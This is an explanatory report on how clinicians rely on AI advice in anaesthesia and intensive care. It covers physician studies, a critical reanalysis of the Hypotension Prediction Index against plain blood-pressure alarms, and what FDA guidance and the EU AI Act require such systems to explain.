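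Citations are another form of explanation, and they can mislead doctors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors multiple-choice questions in dermatology. Each doctor answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with extracts from guidelines and textbooks, judged whether the extracts supported that answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

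The 48 decisions in which the doctor had been right and the model was wrong are more worrying. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the extracts supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. An extract can be about the right disease without proving the answer, and doctors did not reliably notice the difference. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers did not assign supportive extracts at random, so doctors who were already unsure may have been readier to see support for the other answer. The study also had no group without citations, so the gain in accuracy might partly come from a second look at the question.

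*AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made doctors agree more with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. Training does not seem to protect doctors enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT advice with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound advice.

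The best result for explanations comes from outside medicine. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the US law school admission test. People recovered from 27.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and from 47.5% when a language model also explained it. They also agreed more with its right answers. One plausible reason is that the test page contains everything needed to check an argument. A radiologist can partly check an explanation against the scan, but a doctor who reads that a patient needs more vasopressor cannot check the claim this way, because the evidence is in thousands of other patients' records.

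### Bare recommendations for difficult patients

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent experiment on sepsis doses, shows what doctors can do without explanations, which it did not test. In the experiment, 228 US critical-care doctors each worked through up to six difficult cases. The advice came from a program that looks up similar past patients, and it was often poor. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if it had their top rating.

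| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format differed significantly from no advice, though the single recommendation came close to significance (p = 0.077) and was significantly better than the list of options to avoid. This was surprising because Sivaraman and colleagues had designed the two lists to leave doctors more room for their own judgement.

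Doctors did not reliably recognise bad advice. They chose the exact treatment that the program recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. However, doctors who received a poor recommendation often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan, and these neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than ones further off.

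A recommendation without an explanation can evidently prompt a doctor to reconsider. Seeing other doctors' choices can do the same. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a smaller study of sepsis decisions, seeing what peers had done led many clinicians to question their first plan.

### Whether machines should have to explain themselves

Those who want explanations to be compulsory argue, roughly, that clinicians are responsible for catching a machine's errors and cannot do this without knowing its reasons. They also argue that an explanation supplies those reasons and that clinicians have time to use them. Wang and colleagues warn that an anaesthetist who sees a risk score with no rationale can only trust it blindly or ignore it.

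Sivaraman's participants improved on poor recommendations that came with no rationale, which contradicts the claim that doctors are helpless without reasons. In the simulated ward, doctors assessed the patient and chose a dose before they saw the machine's, so they could compare the two. That comparison may have mattered more than the explanations, though only a trial that included a group given no explanations could confirm this. But a doctor who judges advice by how far it is from her own plan will also reject good advice that is unfamiliar. The doctors in the simulation would have stopped more than a quarter of the safe doses.

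Whether an explanation gives the machine's real reasons depends on the method used to produce it. The philosopher Alex John London and, separately, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue that tested reliability matters more than explanation. Ghassemi's group adds that post-hoc explanations can mislead. The dermatology results are consistent with that warning, since many doctors thought an extract supported a wrong answer when none could have. Two methods can also explain the same prediction differently, and *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* raised this problem with critical-care clinicians in Australia. But the experiments do not show that explanations usually do harm. In the Michigan trial, clinicians with heatmaps did slightly better than those without, whichever model they used.

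London draws a comparison with drugs. Doctors have long prescribed medicines whose action they only partly understood, because trials showed that they worked. Wang and colleagues give the example of general anaesthetics, which came into use long before anyone could say how they worked.

This is a strong argument against refusing a well-tested machine merely because it is opaque, but a weaker one for asking no further questions once the average result is good. In a test on the records of 6,928 patients, Sivaraman's program scored better than the doctors overall, but it lost that advantage among patients whose reasonable treatments varied widely, who are the patients doctors most want advice about. The test also relied on importance sampling, which has the weaknesses seen in the AI Clinician's evaluation. A more dependable reliability test would use current patients and report results for the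 difficult ones separately. Comparing results for patients over and under 80 would have exposed the bias in the Michigan team's model without any heatmap.

Explanations can still help the people who build and buy such systems. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and had learned to treat a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. The prediction may have been accurate in the hospital that supplied the records, but it would have failed wherever priests visited for other reasons. Inspecting the model's inputs revealed this problem, which accuracy figures from that hospital would not have shown. An engineer has hours for such a search and can examine thousands of predictions together.

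Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models rather than opaque models or post-hoc explanations of them. The main drawback would be lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues say that interpretable models may be 5–10% worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, but they cite several anaesthesia studies in which a simple regression matched a complex model or came close. In such cases, there is little reason to choose the opaque model.

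None of these experiments compared an interpretable model with an opaque one, so they cannot show whether doctors would catch more errors with Rudin's approach. The invented case of the false BIS reading suggests that her approach would not be enough by itself. The controller's explanation, that the dose is 140 µg/kg/min because the BIS is 20 points above target, would be accurate. But it could reassure an anaesthetist who ought to be worried, because it repeats the false reading. She can at least see from it that the dose depends entirely on the BIS, so she knows which number to check.

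### The time available in an operating room

Doctors spent about 80 seconds on each case in the 2023 sepsis experiment and a median of 106 seconds in Sivaraman's. Those in the simulated ward took more than five minutes per patient. Neither the on-screen cases nor the simulated ward reproduced the time pressure and competing demands of real work.

GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, which takes most people at least 45 seconds to read. In the false-BIS case, the pump would deliver only about 2 mg of unneeded propofol in that time, so an anaesthetist would have time to read one explanation. But the controller changes the dose continually, and she cannot read a paragraph each time. If the patient had stopped breathing, she should not be reading at all. She could use a warning that takes two seconds to read, such as "Poor brain signal, propofol rate up 40%". An anaesthetist who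 uses decision support to plan for a high-risk patient the day before an operation does have time to question a prediction.

It therefore makes sense to require developers to let hospitals and investigators examine how a system works. There is much less reason to accept an on-screen explanation as a safeguard unless the manufacturer has shown that it helps clinicians catch more wrong doses. Nobody appears to have shown this for anaesthesia. Wang and colleagues know of no prospective trial comparing surgical patients' outcomes with explained and unexplained advice. *The Cognitive Transaction* calls for realistic simulations under the time pressure of a live case. A useful simulation would give only some anaesthetists an explanation, feed the pump a false reading in both groups, and measure how long each anaesthetist takes to switch it to manual.

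## The Hypotension Prediction Index: a commercial score tested from outside

Edwards Lifesciences, a device company, developed the Hypotension Prediction Index for its blood-pressure monitors. The index is a number from 0 to 100 that warns of hypotension, defined here as a mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Edwards kept the formula secret, so an anaesthetist who sees the index jump to 90 cannot work out why. Outside researchers have still learned a lot about how well the index predicts hypotension.

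### What Edwards published

The monitor reads the pressure waveform from a catheter in an artery or a cuff on a finger, and updates the index every 20 seconds. An alarm sounds when the index reaches 85. If the index stays there for 40 seconds, a window opens on the screen and suggests that the anaesthetist intervene.

Feras Hatib of Edwards and his colleagues described the development of the index in 2018. They started with 3,022 features of the waveform and about 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23. They trained the model on the records of 1,334 patients and tested it on another 204. The method was logistic regression, one of the simplest in statistics:

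risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₃x₂₃))

Each x is a feature of the waveform, and each b is a fixed weight that sets how much that feature counts. Anyone with the features and weights could check a prediction with a calculator, but Edwards disclosed neither.

In the published results, the index predicted hypotension five minutes ahead with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95 in the test patients. The AUC is the chance that the index scores a randomly chosen reading from before an episode of hypotension as riskier than a randomly chosen reading not followed by one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

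The index has FDA clearance and received strong publicity. A brief from the American Society of Anesthesiologists credits it with "superior predictive ability" over the usual measurements of circulation. In Healthcare IT News' *Hypotension can be fatal, but machine learning can detect it early*, Hatib said that German researchers using the index had managed to "completely eliminate hypotension".

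### How the selection of data flattered the score

In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) questioned a graph in the 2018 paper. It showed that, at one threshold, the index caught more than 60% of coming episodes of hypotension with practically no false alarms. They doubted that anyone could predict blood pressure during surgery with such certainty.

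The methods section contained an explanation. Hatib's team accepted readings at any MAP if they came before hypotension, but took all other readings from the midpoints of half-hour periods in which MAP had stayed above 75 mmHg. A patient whose MAP dropped to 70 and then recovered could not appear in the data. Every reading below 75 therefore came before hypotension, and a model could predict perfectly in that range from the current pressure alone.

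This invented example has 200 readings, half of them followed by hypotension:

| MAP now (mmHg) | Hypotension follows | No hypotension follows | No hypotension follows, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| 70–74 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| 75–79 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 or above | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 70 |

Suppose an alarm sounds whenever MAP is below 75. It catches 70 of the 100 episodes (a sensitivity of 70%) and stays silent for 70 of the 100 harmless readings (a specificity of 70%). The selection removes the 30 harmless readings that would have set it off. Without any change to the alarm, its specificity rises to 100% and its AUC from 0.75 to 0.87.

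Enevoldsen and Vistisen's own simulation gave a similar result, with the AUC rising from 0.75 to 0.93. The effect also appears in real patients. In *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London (2022) cite a French study in which researchers predicted hypotension by extending the recent trend in MAP in a straight line. When they applied a similar restriction to their data, the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.88.

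The selection could have damaged the model as well as its test results. If a MAP below 75 always meant hypotension in the training data, other features of the waveform could only make predictions worse in that range, so training would have given them little weight.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen found eight studies in which other researchers had tested the index on new patients, but most were inconclusive. Three had selected their data in the same way, and three more showed the same suspicious curve but did not report how the harmless readings were chosen. One study that avoided the problem had an AUC of only 0.77, though it included just 77 episodes. A Dutch thesis by Ligtenberg (2021) had already pointed to possible bias in the earlier tests.

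Only one of the eight had compared the index with current MAP, which every anaesthetist can already see. The 2018 paper instead compared it with the recent change in MAP, a weak comparator because a fall from 100 to 90 mmHg is much less worrying than an equal fall from 80 to 70.

### The makers' reply and the comparison with MAP

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) replied on the makers' behalf in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. Hatib was one of the 14 authors, five of whom were Edwards employees. They reanalysed about 4 million readings from 2,022 patients, starting from each reading and checking whether hypotension followed. For patients with an arterial catheter, the index's AUC at five minutes fell from 0.957 with the old method to 0.923. They concluded that its usefulness "remained excellent".

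The AUC was 0.923 for the index and 0.932 for MAP alone. This difference is too small to show that MAP is better, but it does not support the claim that the index is superior.

Davies and colleagues objected that any measurement that changes gradually will predict its own future values. Heart rate does this very well too, and a pressure falling to 65 mmHg has to pass through 70 first. This is true but doesn't help the index, because if the current pressure already provides most of the information that can predict hypotension, a commercial product has to add some of the rest to justify its price.

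They also denied that the index copies MAP. They said that none of its 23 features is MAP and that the index had ranged from 7 to 98 at a MAP of 75. That rules out an exact copy, but the extremes of so many readings don't show the index's typical value at that pressure. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* reports a rank correlation of 0.99 between the index and MAP in a study of 100 patients. In the makers' data, MAP accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. These two figures are closer than they look, because a rank correlation can be nearly perfect even when the relationship is curved.

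Their most practical argument was that treating every MAP reading of 72 mmHg, the best threshold in their data, would mean overtreatment. Only 18% of those readings were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes, so treatment would have been unnecessary 82% of the time. However, an alarm set at 72 would also sound at lower, more dangerous pressures such as 66, so the 18% figure understates how often the alarm would be right.

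The index has the same problem with false alarms. At its best threshold for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 84%, compared with 86% for both using MAP. If hypotension followed 70 of every 1,000 readings, the index would give 61 correct warnings and 149 false ones, and MAP would give 60 correct and 130 false. Roughly 70% of the warnings would be false either way, despite an AUC above 0.9, because harmless readings far outnumber those followed by hypotension. In a review of the evidence, *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*, Mukkamala, Schnetz and colleagues (2025) also concluded that about 30% of the index's warnings are correct, and that a MAP threshold of 72 or 73 does as well as an index threshold of 85.

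One of the makers' analyses did favour the index, which sorted patients' readings into risk groups slightly better than MAP did. The net improvement was 7.6%, but rose to 45% when the calculation gave ten times as much weight to readings without hypotension.

The most useful comparison for an anaesthetist is by Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*. Three of them had also signed the makers' reply. They used recordings from 91 operations in Amsterdam during which the staff could not see the index, and compared the alarms as they would actually sound:

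| Alarm | Average warning | Alarms followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| MAP below 70 | 1.8 minutes | 32% | 1.4% |
| MAP below 72 | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| MAP below 75 | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

The 40-second version of the index was clearly the best at avoiding false alarms, but the differences largely disappeared when Rellum and colleagues made the MAP alarms wait 40 seconds too. The advantage came from the delay, which any monitor could copy, and not from the index's secret features. Neither kind of alarm gave close to the 15 minutes' warning for which Edwards had tested the index.

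*The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* (Vistisen and Enevoldsen, 2024) now slightly overstates the case, because the makers' reanalysis shows that the index does predict hypotension. But nobody has convincingly shown that it does so better than the blood pressure reading already on the monitor.

### Less hypotension, but no fewer injured kidneys

A warning could still help patients if it made staff act sooner. In a German trial of nearly 50 hip replacement patients, published in 2020, the median number of episodes of hypotension was 0 when anaesthetists used the index and 5 under routine care. Hatib probably had this trial in mind, although some patients in the index group did have episodes. In a Dutch trial published the same year, the median time in hypotension was 8.0 minutes with the index and 32.7 minutes without it.

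The third trial of 2020, led by Kamal Maheshwari, was larger (214 patients) and found no difference. Staff acted on only about half of the alarms. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, Maheshwari's team suggested that the warnings came too late, that the treatment instructions were too complicated, or that anaesthetists ignored them. A Greek trial in 2021 found less hypotension with the index but more time with high blood pressure, which is consistent with overtreatment.

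Later trials looked at the kidneys, which low blood pressure may damage. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial of 150 patients having lung surgery. The index group had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension, but 5 of its 75 patients had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 in the other group. These numbers are too small to show whether using the index helps or harms the kidneys.

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial so far. It randomised 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, all of which already had experience with the index. Edwards supplied nothing for the trial and took no part in it.

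| Outcome | Index | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 28 of 459 (6.1%) | 32 of 458 (7.0%) |
| Any complication within 30 days | 146 (31.9%) | 136 (29.7%) |
| Death within 30 days | 5 (1.1%) | 4 (0.9%) |
| Median hospital stay | 6 days | 6 days |

The risk ratio for kidney injury was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.49, so the trial cannot exclude an important benefit or harm. The investigators also did not record blood pressure during the operations or how closely staff followed the instructions. The index group may therefore have had no less hypotension than the others, or it may have had less without any difference to their kidneys.

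In *Beyond the numbers*, Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026) give reasons to take the second possibility seriously. Patients whose pressure drops easily may have weaker hearts or more difficult operations, which could harm the kidneys anyway. Blood flow through a kidney also depends on the pressure in its veins, and the index group received more vasopressors, which may have worsened that flow. However, in an earlier French trial, setting each patient's target according to their normal blood pressure reduced organ problems after surgery. Blood pressure may therefore matter even if 65 mmHg is not the right limit for everyone.

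A newer trial from Giessen in Germany, *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, again reports less hypotension with the index. Its design is better for finding out why, because a third group was treated according to a fixed plan without the index. But with about 25 patients in each group, the trial is far too small to support conclusions about kidney injury.

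None of these trials compared the index with a plain MAP alarm at 72 or 75 mmHg that triggered the same treatment, so the reductions in hypotension may come from treating patients earlier and watching them more closely. However, adding alarms does not guarantee an improvement. In a trial of 1,598 patients cited by Wijeysundera and colleagues, extra alerts for low blood pressure made no difference, but they went off only once the pressure was already low.

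### What the secrecy hid

Wang and colleagues class the index as "deployed but opaque". Its formula is simple enough for a statistics course, and an anaesthetist cannot follow it mainly because Edwards will not release it. Releasing it would not solve everything, since each of the 23 features combines several measurements and might mean little to a clinician. The AI Clinician is opaque for almost the opposite reason, because its code is public but its doses are hard to trace back to the old records.

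The formula would not have revealed the problem with the data either, because weights show how a model uses its inputs, not which readings its developers left out. Enevoldsen and Vistisen found the problem in one paragraph and one graph. Later researchers needed only the index, the MAP at the same moment and what happened next, all of which a monitor can record.

Because the formula is secret, the two Danish researchers could simulate only mean arterial pressure (MAP) and could not prove that the index itself was biased. Nobody outside Edwards can confirm that MAP is not among the model's features, or retrain the model on better data. Edwards has a legitimate reason to stop competitors from copying the model's weights, but that does not justify being vague about how it selected the data or leaving out a comparison with MAP.

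### What to ask before buying, and who answers for a wrong warning

A hospital should ask the manufacturer how the index compares with MAP alone in the same patients, with every reading included and the alarm settings its staff will use. An AUC is not enough, because an anaesthetist cannot work out from it how many alarms will be false. The hospital should also ask for results in patients like its own. For example, the index did much worse in a small study of 20 people having liver transplants.

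The hospital could then run the index for a few months with the screen hidden, as in the Amsterdam study, and count the alarms. It would not need access to the formula, but the contract would have to let it export the readings and publish the results. If a MAP alarm with a 40-second delay did as well, the hospital could decide not to buy the index.

Suppose the index reaches 88 while a patient's MAP is steady at 76 mmHg. The anaesthetist gives a vasopressor, the pressure rises sharply, and the patient bleeds. She is accountable for giving the drug, because the index is only advisory and she could see that the pressure was not falling. If the hospital's protocol required her to treat every score above 85, the hospital is accountable for that rule, particularly if it knew that most such warnings are false. The manufacturer is accountable for what it told them both about the index's accuracy.

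It would be hard to prove that this warning was false, because once she has given the drug, nobody can know whether the pressure would have fallen without it. Hospitals should therefore judge large numbers of warnings together, from periods when staff could not see them, rather than one patient at a time.

Suppose the index stays at 30 and the patient's blood pressure collapses because the surgeon has cut a blood vessel. No earlier waveform could have predicted that, and the anaesthetist is not to blame for failing to foresee it, but she is still accountable for how quickly she responds once the pressure is low. The hospital would share the blame for a slow response if it had switched off the ordinary pressure alarm, or given her a second patient to watch, because it trusted the index to warn her.

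## What United States and European rules require a system to explain

The FDA cleared the Hypotension Prediction Index although Edwards keeps the formula secret from users. American and European law still require manufacturers and hospitals to explain some things, but the duties depend on the product, on who is asking and, in Europe, on the date. Three products illustrate the differences: the propofol controller from the case of the false BIS reading, which follows a fixed proportional-integral formula; a hypothetical commercial version of the AI Clinician that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor in sepsis; and the Hypotension Prediction Index.

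### Four tests for escaping device regulation in the United States

In December 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore out of the FDA's control, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, the software must pass four tests. The FDA interprets them in guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, the version transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The statute is binding and the guidance is not. The last three columns below apply the guidance to the three products:

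| Test | To pass, the software must | Propofol controller | Sepsis adviser | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system | Fails | Depends on its inputs | Fails |
| Information | Display, analyse or print medical information | Fails | Depends on its inputs | Fails |
| Recommendation | Support or give recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgement | Fails | Passes if it lists options | Fails |
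| Independent review | Let her "independently review the basis" of the advice, so that she does not mainly rely on it | Fails | Fails if the decision is urgent | Fails |

The FDA treats a single blood pressure of 120/80 as medical information. Repeated measurements of a signal count as a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern fails the signal test. The index reads the arterial pressure waveform and the controller follows a stream of readings from the brain, so both are devices regardless of what they explain. The index would still be a device even if Edwards published all 23 weights.

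A controller probably fails the signal test even if another company's monitor has already turned the brain signal into a number. Under the guidance, software fails the test if it looks for an abnormal rhythm in the output of an FDA-cleared heart monitor, or if it checks hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings taken from a patient's record.

It is harder to tell whether the sepsis adviser would be regulated as a device. In one FDA example, software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids can stay outside device regulation. The AI Clinician's four-hourly summaries, which include heart rate, are much closer to the hourly readings. The FDA describes a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling, but does not say how many readings a day count as a pattern. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could build an adviser that used only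 the morning's laboratory results and one set of vital signs.

The company would also have to change the output. The AI Clinician recommends one combination of doses, and under the FDA's reading a specific treatment instruction fails the recommendation test. Since January the FDA has said it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. This exception is little help in sepsis, where doctors disagree about the right dose. The company could have the software offer two or three options instead.

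Such an adviser could still fail on independent review because of time pressure. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. Software that recommends a vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing therefore remains regulated as a device, however well it explains the dose. Software that advises on the next day's fluids for a stable patient might pass. The FDA looks at the urgency of the decision, and a patient in shock cannot wait for the program's next step, even though the manufacturer could argue that four-hour steps leave plenty of time to read the explanation.

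The FDA's reason is automation bias, which it thinks gets worse under time pressure. The agency distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. An explanation could help only with the first error, since the doctor has nothing to review when the program gives no prompt.

Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) quotes the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, as saying that the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm found that the revision was not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. Its view seems right for products used in anaesthesia and intensive care, because most of them read signals or support urgent decisions, and the FDA did not relax its restrictions on either function.

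### What a clinician must be able to review

For software that might qualify, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer give the clinician four kinds of information in plain language:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs, how staff should obtain them and how good they must be
- how the developers built and tested it, including which patients the data came from and how well it worked in different groups
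- facts about the patient in front of her, including missing or unexpected values

This applies even if the software is complex or proprietary. But the manufacturer can describe the software's general approach, such as statistical modelling or an expert panel, without publishing a formula. It can also satisfy the statute in other ways if the clinician can still review the basis of the advice.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten hospitals suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, and the label describes the program's purpose, users and outputs. The program still fails because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the suggestion.

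The same information about the Hypotension Prediction Index could have helped doctors, since a clinician who knows how a company selected its data has some chance of noticing a gap. However, the FDA's list applies to software whose maker wants it exempted from regulation, and the index could never have qualified for an exemption.

### What regulated devices disclose

The FDA examines a regulated device before sale and can see material that the manufacturer keeps from everyone else. Under the general federal rule on labelling, the manufacturer of a prescription device must tell practitioners how to use it safely and for its intended purpose, including any relevant hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions. The rule does not mention formulas or reasons for individual outputs. The FDA usually publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision, sometimes a detailed one, as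 it did for Sedasys.

FDA guidance goes further than the labelling rule, for example in its recommendations on logs for closed-loop devices. In draft guidance on devices with AI from January 2025, the agency suggested that manufacturers describe the model, its data and its performance in a short standard summary, often called a model card. Manufacturers do not have to follow these recommendations and can propose another way to show that a device is safe.

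In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices once they are in ordinary use, where a change in patients or practice can make a model less accurate. For the index, the outside tests showed that such measurement could be more useful than an explanation. The decision-support guidance is final, though the FDA accepts comments on it at any time.

The American system has a reasonable logic. The manufacturer gives clinicians the means to check the advice when they have time, and the FDA checks the product when they do not. But the FDA does most of its checking before sale and considers patients in general. Neither route gives a patient who woke up with a heart injury a right to know why the pump gave her a particular dose. She would have to ask her doctors or sue.

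### Whether a fixed formula is artificial intelligence

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies only to an "AI system", which it defines as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined only by people.

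The propofol controller almost certainly falls outside this definition, because it only applies a formula that engineers wrote, using gains they chose. It acts on its own, but the definition requires more than autonomy. If the engineers had instead trained a program on old anaesthetic records to choose the gains, the controller could fall within the definition.

The AI Clinician falls inside, although its final policy is just a lookup table, because a program derived the doses from patients' records.

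The index probably counts as AI, and a manufacturer would be unwise to assume otherwise. Edwards used patients' records to choose its features and set their weights, which is what people ordinarily mean by machine learning. Some doubt remains because the index uses logistic regression, an old statistical method that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI mention in a passage about methods that do not go beyond basic data processing. AsisTIVA's status is also uncertain, because it refits its dose curve to each patient but does so by a written rule.

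The AI Act may therefore impose no requirements on the machine with the most direct control over a patient, but many on a program that only advises. This is defensible for opacity, since a fixed formula is easy to explain. It makes less sense for supervision, because an anaesthetist can trust a simple controller too much and may need its log just as badly when something goes wrong. Device law has to cover those risks. It puts closed-loop systems in class III, its highest risk class, and requires instructions that describe the device's remaining risks and limits.

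### How a medical device becomes high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system becomes high-risk through device law if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and that device needs a third-party assessment, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* sets out. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, carries out this assessment. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of official answers on how the two laws interact, most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk, but this does not change their class under device law.

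The sepsis adviser and the index would both need assessment by a notified body, because software that informs treatment or monitors vital signs is normally in class IIa or above. An adviser that a hospital built for its own patients might not need it, because device law exempts in-house devices from this assessment if the hospital meets certain conditions. Without the assessment, the adviser would not become high-risk by this route.

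The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance no longer counts as one. A neural network that runs a propofol pump would still count, because the regulation defines any component whose failure would endanger health as a safety component.

### Transparency, oversight and records

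Article 13 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance in particular groups of patients. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable".

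How much this would change for the index is debatable. An anaesthetist could say that she cannot interpret a score of 90 without knowing what raised it. Edwards could reply that 90 means a high risk of hypotension, and that she can judge how seriously to take it from a table of correct and false warnings. The text fits Edwards' reading better, because it requires that users be able to interpret the output, not reconstruct it. It also does not plainly require a manufacturer to compare its score with the ordinary blood pressure reading, although that comparison turned out to be the most revealing test of the index.

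Article 14, on human oversight, requires the manufacturer to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Stopping safely is easy with a sepsis adviser, because the doctor can ignore the dose it recommends. For a neural network that controlled propofol, it would mean returning to the infusion rate from before the fault rather than cutting off the drug.

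Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that others can trace risks and monitor how it works. The Act lists minimum contents for the logs of some biometric systems but not for medical devices. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy a regulator with a log that lacked the raw brain signal.

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, which here are hospitals. A hospital must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system's performance, and if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the manufacturer. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. That is much shorter than the three years an injured patient normally has to claim under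 the new product liability rules, counted from when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. A hospital that deleted its logs after seven months could therefore comply with Article 26 and still leave her without her best evidence.

The support and authority that Article 26 requires could matter more to an anaesthetist than any on-screen explanation. A hospital that has her watch two patients at once, or disciplines staff who override the system, can hardly claim to support her oversight.

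### When the duties begin

None of these four articles applies to medical devices yet. Regulation 2026/1744, which Parliament approved by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to promote staff's understanding of AI (softened in July 2026) |
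| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can replace AI Act duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | End of the exemption for older systems intended for public authorities |

Hospitals must already help their staff understand the AI they use, but the regulation explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

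If a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a model in the EU before August 2028, it can keep selling new units without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Hospitals in several European countries already use the index, so Edwards could keep selling the present version under this exemption. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. The 2030 deadline limits it for systems intended for public authorities, but the regulation does not specify whether these include public hospitals.

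The Commission can also limit the manufacturer's duties on transparency, oversight and logging where device law gives at least equal protection. This power does not cover the hospital's duties under Article 26, which is outside the range of articles the regulation lists.

### The medical-device reform

A second reform could still remove most of these duties from medical devices. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a bill to simplify the device regulations (COM(2025) 1023; Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026). One clause would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, only the classification rule, a rule on testing in real conditions and some closing provisions fully apply, and none of these requires an explanation to hospitals.

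According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed instead on 7 May 2026 to leave devices in Section A during negotiations on Regulation 2026/1744. The final text moved only machinery. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that Parliament wanted to build the AI duties into the laws on each type of product, but that the Council's preference for parallel rules prevailed. MedTech Europe, an industry body, now calls the device reform the "critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns.

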